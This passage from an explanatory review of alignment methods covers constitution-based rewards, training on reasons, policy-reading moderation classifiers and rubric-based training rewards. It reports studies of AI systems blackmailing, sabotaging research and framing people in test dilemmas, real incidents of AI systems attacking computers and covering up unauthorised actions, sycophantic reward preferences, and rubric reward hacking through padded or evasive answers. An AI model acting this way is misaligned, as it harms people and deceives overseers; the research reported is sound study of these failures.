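The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, one of the three models they tested, so a sycophantic response earned a higher reward. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. All three had ranked responses with guidance from the same constitution, which discourages sycophancy. But the weights come from the rankings, and a model given a principle against flattery can still rank a flattering response higher. Gemma most likely acquired this preference in its earlier training. A positive weight could also come from overlap between items, just as Hoffman's clinician appeared to use a cue that was unrelated to the ratings. With 89 items, some of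 them closely related, a single weight is not reliable evidence of Gemma's preferences.

Gaebler and colleagues' reward had a separate term for sycophancy, so they could change the weight of that term. They used the reward to pick the best of several responses to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the picks. To measure the result, they asked each model to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader's scores were imprecise.

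The team also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights. Within those limits, the rankings still determined how much each behaviour mattered. This prevents accidental rewards for behaviour that is undesirable under the constitution, without anyone having to notice them one by one. But if the rankings favour sycophancy, the constrained fit will usually set its weight to zero, and a developer who wants to discourage it must still choose a negative weight. The constrained version gave qualitatively similar results in the experiments, so it is mostly useful as a safeguard.

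In another experiment, the researchers altered a growing share of preference labels to favour recommending stereotypically female jobs to women and stereotypically male jobs to men. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with the item-based reward changed little, with or without constraints on the signs. The relevant item measured whether a person's gender affected the recommendation but not which gender benefited, so the reward could hardly learn a preference for stereotypes.

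The same restriction would also exclude good qualities that none of the 329 items describes. An ordinary reward model can learn those qualities, but it can also learn the prejudice. Which risk is worse depends on the task, and it seems easier to list what matters in a fair job recommendation than in a good story.

Naming several aims in a constitution also doesn't settle how to balance them. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on helpfulness, the trained models became both more helpful and more harmful on requests where the aims conflicted, so someone had to decide how far to raise it. The experiments hardly tested the reward for reward hacking, because the training only picked from a fixed pool of responses, which put far less pressure on the reward than reinforcement learning would.

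### Training on reasons

A developer can also teach a model the principles directly, hoping it will apply them in new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. They measured how often a model misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

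| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 3% |
| The same method with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The difference between 15% and 3% is the most informative. In both datasets the assistant always behaved well, but in the second it was more likely to explain its decision in terms of its values. To get these explanations, the researchers added instructions when generating the responses and removed them before training. They saw similar results when all the datasets had the same number of examples. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the reasons that it had not learned from the decisions alone, although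 the instructions may have improved the responses in other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic then used in training. This worked even worse than a simple check that the assistant had behaved well. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising proper conduct in these situations.

The advice data is less similar to the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Training on it took 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of dilemmas, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas resembling the test had improved the test score but not performance on separate audits, so it mostly hid the problem. To produce the advice data, Claude wrote a response to each scenario and then rewrote it using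 the relevant section of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The constitution evidently helped, but Claude had to work out how each section applied to each case.

In other experiments, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Work by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggests why documents might help. They trained models on texts discussing a specification, then gave them identical examples of good behaviour. The models could learn different values depending on the specification. The examples alone fitted several standards, much as running to the right in CoinRun fits several goals, and the documents influenced which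 standard a model learned.

Lindsey gave a less hopeful account of the same company's models in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

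The two accounts agree about the limits of training on narrow demonstrations, which in *Teaching Claude Why* improved behaviour little beyond the test that the demonstrations resembled. They differ on how well the better methods generalise. Kutasov and colleagues offer controlled comparisons, but on older models and a limited set of tests, and they warn that the tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's statement is a general assessment in a document about research priorities, so it can't be compared directly with their percentages. It still deserves weight because it came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet its own researchers still regarded generalisation as a problem. On this evidence, training on reasons and documents carries over to new situations better than training on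 examples of good conduct alone, but a developer can't assume that a model will follow its constitution in untested situations.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

Content moderation allows a more direct comparison between labels and written rules, since the task is only to sort items. An ordinary classifier learns the boundary from items that people have labelled under a written policy, without being given the policy itself. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take a policy and an item as input and reason about whether the item breaks the policy, so a developer can change the rules by editing the text.

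These models still depend on human judgment, even if nobody has labelled examples under the particular policy that a developer gives them. OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained to interpret policies by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions about how to apply them.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results on three tests. In the internal test, a model is given several policies at once and gets credit only if it applies all of them correctly. The other two use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) and recall (the share of violations that the model flags).

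| Model | Several policies, all correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The low figures in the first column partly reflect the strict scoring. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training in policy reading clearly helped on this test but made less difference on the other two. The table doesn't include a classifier trained on labels for the same task, but OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends considering one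 for complex risks. This advantage resembles the articulability gap, and its cause is uncertain in the same way.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, then gave the same models either the written policy or examples of earlier decisions. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the best choice of examples. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only about 27 of these posts were violations, so the two Gemini scores could easily be this close even if one method were better. With the policy, Gemini would have caught about 18 of the violations and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts.

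Examples roughly tripled the cost for Gemini and made open models more than six times slower, because the models had to process them with every post. When Majumdar and colleagues added the scope and exceptions for each category to a list of categories, models flagged about half as many posts and F1 rose by up to 25%. Written rules can evidently capture much of what separates a violation from an acceptable post on Bluesky.

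The models still interpreted the rules differently. One sometimes labelled a post rude that another considered acceptable. When asked for reasons, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. On a set of posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. A citation gives a moderator something specific to correct, though it doesn't prove that the rule caused the decision. Llama Guard, a specialised safety classifier, scored only 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from. Giving it the full policy did not close the gap, so a model trained on one set of categories may not adapt easily to another.

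A label-trained classifier suits a stable category with plenty of good labels, especially when a site must check every post quickly and cheaply. A policy-reading model suits a new or changing risk with few examples, and decisions that someone may need to explain or appeal. If a gaming forum starts to allow posts about cheating in single-player games, it can edit one sentence of the policy the model reads, whereas a label-trained classifier would need new labels and retraining.

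Some newer systems reduce the cost of retraining by separating the description of an item from the decision about it. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), one model describes a post and another applies the policy to the description. The second model came within 0.2% of the F1 score of a version trained on the full data, although its training included no real examples of violations. But a quality that the description leaves out can't affect the decision, so this design suits rules about what a post contains better than standards that depend on its tone.

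Moderators who can recognise a violation but can't define it could use a library of decided cases. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that finds earlier posts similar to a new one and classifies the new post by a vote over their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. They still have to relabel the affected cases consistently, and the model that measures similarity between posts stays fixed.

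Many sites will want to combine these methods. For risks such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant, and then has Safety Reasoner check it against a detailed policy. The classifiers have to miss as little as possible, because Safety Reasoner checks only the content they pick out.

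## Trials of rubrics: checklists as graders and as training rewards

A moderation filter only has to separate violations from acceptable posts. Training a chatbot requires finer distinctions, because the model learns from differences in quality between responses that may all be acceptable. A rubric can supply these distinctions by giving each response a total score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics ranging from one overall grade, through separate scores for qualities such as clarity, to lists of yes-or-no questions. Developers mostly use the yes-or-no lists for training.

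HealthBench, the medical test on which physicians often disagreed, works this way. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It has 5,000 conversations, each with physician-written criteria, and covers seven themes and five aspects of quality. One criterion is that an answer should state an emergency referral clearly, not bury it in text. The leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower, and they still handled emergencies unreliably.

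### From criteria to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The model that wrote the rubric saw a reference answer and produced 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini checked them against the criteria. The reward for a response was

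$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The table applies this to an invented rubric for the message "My baby has a fever".

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks how old the baby is | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
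| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | 3.9 in total | 2.6/3.9 = 0.67 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

Response B wins although it omits the most important advice, because three minor criteria together outweigh the essential one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without fixed weights, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. They describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but hard to tune.

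### Gains over other training rewards

On HealthBench, the best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's direct scores. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics specific to each prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. This let them compare model-written rubrics with physician-written ones. In every version with a rubric, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall score.

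| What the judge had when scoring a response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer added 8.1 points, and giving the writer a reference answer added another 3.9. Model-written rubrics that used reference answers did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the HealthBench results, so a policy that had only learned to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini would have done well on HealthBench too. The gain on the multiple-choice test is smaller but does not have this weakness.

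In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly. For each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, small models wrote responses of varying quality. A larger model listed the ways a response could fail, then scored the responses on each item from 0 to 100. If a program could check an item, such as how often a letter appears, the program's result and the model's score counted equally. The researchers turned the weighted scores into comparisons between responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them. They trained other policies on comparisons from two public reward models and from the larger model scoring without a checklist.

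| Source of the comparisons | FollowBench: all constraints met | InFoBench: requirements met | Arena-Hard: win rate | AlpacaEval: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4% | 78.1% | 51.3% | 33.5% |
| Judge with checklist | 75.3% | 84.1% | 54.6% | 36.2% |
| Judge without checklist | 70.3% | 76.1% | 51.0% | 28.8% |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5% | 82.0% | 55.1% | 44.8% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4% | 83.5% | 50.8% | 37.6% |

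The checklist helped the judge, since the same judge without one made the policy slightly worse on all four tests. The title's claim that checklists are better than reward models holds only for some tests. Checklists did better on FollowBench and InFoBench, which count how many stated requirements a response meets. Both reward models did better on AlpacaEval, which compares whole responses, and Skywork also did slightly better on Arena-Hard. Checklists therefore seem most useful when the user's instruction states much of the standard.

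Seeing sample responses also helped the checklist writer. Checklists made from the instruction alone raised the FollowBench score only to 72.8%. Similarly, Shankar and colleagues found that people work out their criteria partly by grading.

### When the criteria don't settle the winner

Two responses can each meet criteria that the other misses. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the two, while Answer B briefly recommends one of them.

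| Criterion | A | B | One weighting | Another weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting and loses by the same margin under the other. The rubric permits both weightings, so it does not determine a winner.

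Pan and colleagues tested whether judges recognise conflicts, where each response is better than the other on at least one criterion. They told six open models which of five criteria each response met. The instructions allowed a model to pick a winner only if one response was better on some criterion and worse on none, and explicitly ruled out going by the majority of criteria. All six models correctly judged every pair that had no conflict. In the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these choices depended on the order of the responses, and the other 577 all followed the majority of criteria.

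Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated the problem, with three models breaking the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model that had to read the responses and check the criteria itself, never broke it in 400 attempts. But when the instructions left the trade-off open, it picked a winner in 44% of the same cases, and in two-thirds of those it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. Picking a winner here requires an assumption, but a developer who sees only the verdict can't tell that the judge's own priorities decided it.

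A judge that follows a clear rule can still disagree with the raters if it scores the criteria differently. Raters for MultiPref, the dataset of chat comparisons, had judged each pair for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to these scores, without a language model. Across 2,707 pairs, the rule picked the response that a rater had not preferred in 0.6% of cases when it used that rater's own scores. This rose to 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' scores. The increase was similar with one other rater's scores, so averaging was not the cause.

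The 0.6% may be too low, because raters could have adjusted their criterion scores to fit a verdict they had already reached. The 28.8% still suggests that raters who agreed on the criteria and how to combine them would often disagree about which response was better.

A developer can settle more cases by specifying which trade-offs are acceptable. On HUMAINE, another set of human comparisons, Pan and colleagues allowed each of four criteria to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight, which decided 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons. These verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where the criteria did not conflict. A weighted-sum reward settles nearly every conflict this way, so the quality of its verdicts depends on the weights, which Gunjal and colleagues chose by hand.

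### Errors by the judge

A policy can earn a high rubric score without deserving it, either because the judge credits criteria that the response doesn't meet or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. The judge was the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in training. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

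Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was wrong in the panel's view. The training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Wrong credit rose about as much in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

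The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They credited a response that met only part of a criterion (36.0% of 53,447 cases), that only implied the required content or left some of it out (34.6%), or that covered the right topic without making the specific point (29.4%). GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

*MetaRubric*, by Fan and Yoon (2026), describes a more direct test. The researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited in the intact responses, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8% of its own. Deleting generic statements instead left 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit in place, respectively, so the judges detected the missing required content only some of the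 time. GPT-5.5 may have left enough in some responses to justify the credit, but probably not in most.

The panel members are also models and can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and scientific experts on other responses, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. The panel members scored 79–81%, which means they agreed with the experts about as closely as human graders agree with one another. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80%, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in its runs may have been correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76% in medicine and 75% in science, only about five points lower than the others, but it did far worse once a policy had trained against it. A developer who tests a judge only on ordinary responses could easily miss this weakness.

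Because a panel is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses became when the rubric was removed from the prompt. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. Changes in the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training while the reward was still rising, which a developer could have taken as a signal to stop. But the gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, since it measures only how closely the policy follows it.

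### Gaps in the rubric

A stronger judge can't reward a quality that no criterion covers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare responses from the original policy with responses from the final policy of the medical run that used the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

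| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the criteria mostly reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the first group, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. Its responses became almost three times as long and contained more false claims.

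Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also put most of their weight (76.1%) on the presence of content. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy on a more balanced rubric, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

The judges without rubrics still had written criteria. Their instructions listed five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, and required them to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This rule is sensible for medical answers, but it probably made the judges harsher on the trained policy. No physician compared the two policies.

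The choice of judge can also reverse the result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which two models judged policies before and after rubric training. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained policy.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

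The two judges agree that training made the medical answers worse, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' main result. They disagree almost completely about the science answers, so a decline there is much less certain. Both nearly always preferred the trained policy's writing, so rubric training isn't always harmful, even where the standard is hard to state. Human readers might not share that preference.

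### Adding and dropping criteria during training

If a rubric omits important criteria, a developer can look for them while the policy trains. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version. The model wrote new criteria, usually about eight per prompt, for differences that the human-written rubric didn't cover. One new criterion was to avoid listing too many things, the kind of criterion that Mahmoud and colleagues found to be scarce.

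Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do in one training step:

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le S \sum_{k\ \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ are the changes to the policy that training on the full standard and on the rubric would produce, and $S$ depends on how sensitive the policy's output is to its parameters. Adding a real criterion to the rubric lowers the limit but may not lower the error itself. The formula assumes that the full standard is a weighted sum of criteria, which may not be true of good writing.

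| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| With criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The added criteria helped on every measure, but the adjusted column shows that much of the apparent progress was associated with longer answers. Human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the length-adjusted rate. With the added criteria, the adjusted rate rose by only 2.2 points from its starting value. A model judged which differences between responses were improvements, so the method is unlikely to find a criterion that the model doesn't recognise.

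Fan and Yoon revise the wording of criteria as well. For example, a judge credited a response for "considering" where a patient lived when it had only mentioned that guidelines vary by region. A revised criterion would require the response to ask where the patient lives. Their system accepts a revision only if it brings the judge closer to reference judgments on held-out cases, which helps stop the rubric drifting towards whatever the policy already does. The judge must also check separately that the required content is present and supported. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, rose by 6 to 20 points more than with an unchanging judge. These gains can't be attributed to the revisions alone, because Fan and Yoon also added a reward for responses from which another model could answer factual questions.

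In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. Within a step, they score all responses to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" gets no reward for the summary when that criterion is left out.

Yang and colleagues trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to track their quality on other tests. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy (8 billion parameters).

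| | HealthBench's hard subset | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Peak without dropout | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Peak with half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 69.8% |
| Late average without dropout | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Late average with half the criteria dropped | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. The peaks are close, so a developer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from dropout, but that moment is hard to find. Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

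Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are missing only 12.5% of the time. Keeping or dropping all three together raises this to 50%, and this improved the results further in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Neither version adds criteria that the rubric lacks.

### Grouping criteria

The fever example also shows a weakness of weighted sums: minor criteria can make up for missing a vital one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Suppose the advice about urgent care, the question about age and the warning about aspirin form a safety group with a weight of 2.6, and the other three criteria form a home-care group with a weight of 1.3. Response A passes only the safety group and scores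 0.67, while Response B passes only the home-care group and scores 0.33, which reverses their order under the weighted sum.

The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as one description. Each description ends with a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. To test the method, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts. They measured its *coverage* with HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, and its *appropriateness* with separate HealthBench criteria that reflect physician consensus and did not appear in training.

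| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The weighted sum improved coverage but more than halved appropriateness. In response to "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Limiting response length hardly helped. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the way the criteria were combined caused part of the damage.

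A test on the untrained policy's answers suggests why. Adding the name of a relevant item without explaining it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

ProRubric improves on the weighted sum, but it left appropriateness 17 points below where it began. It still adds up the groups' scores, so a policy can gain by writing more. In medicine, having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked just as well and needs no grouping. In science, simple regrouping and overall scores recovered little, and the rewritten descriptions did better.

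Reinforcement learning may not have been the best choice for the medical task. The researchers also trained the policy to imitate example responses from the collection that supplied the rubrics. This raised its appropriateness to 66.3 and gave it about the same overall HealthBench score as ProRubric, but its score fell by 5.7 points on a multiple-choice medical exam and by 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. A language-model judge scored both appropriateness and coverage, and patients or physicians might weigh the two differently.

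### Can a list of criteria ever be complete?

In *Creative Quality Alignment*, Zou and Xu (2026) argue that no finite rubric can fully represent a quality such as good fiction. They cite the testing expert Samuel Messick, whose term *construct under-representation* (1994) describes a test that covers less than the quality its designers want to measure. Rubric writers choose their criteria in advance, but a good story may succeed in a way they did not anticipate. Zou and Xu add that the parts of a story depend on one another. A character's psychology affects the logic of the plot, which affects the tone, so scoring the parts separately misses how well they fit together, however the scores are weighted.

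The objection about interactions applies more to weighted sums than to rubrics in general. Grouped criteria let the value of one depend on another, and a judge that reads the whole list before giving one score can account for any interaction. Unforeseen merits are a harder problem, but a reward model may miss them too if nothing similar appeared in its training data. An incomplete list can still be a good one. Written criteria captured most of what Spangher and colleagues' trained model could predict about joke upvotes. Zou and Xu say that their own detailed annotation scheme failed, but we can't tell from one failure how much a better scheme would miss.

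A developer could try to cover what the list omits with a criterion such as "is well written overall", but the judge would then have to decide for itself what that criterion requires, as it did with Anthropic's single principle of doing what is best for humanity.

The main reply to Zou and Xu is that people can inspect and correct a rubric. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on each criterion can be turned into a preference between two responses, but can't be recovered from one. If a policy trained on a rubric starts to behave badly, a developer can look up which criteria it earned credit for, which isn't possible with an ordinary reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues could find that 90.2% of the weight rewarded presence because they could read and count the criteria.

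Developers have made such corrections. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added to every checklist an item that required a direct answer without off-topic material.

But someone reading a rubric may not notice what it leaves out. A physician could approve every criterion in the fever example and still not think to forbid a 10,000-character reply until the model being trained produced one.
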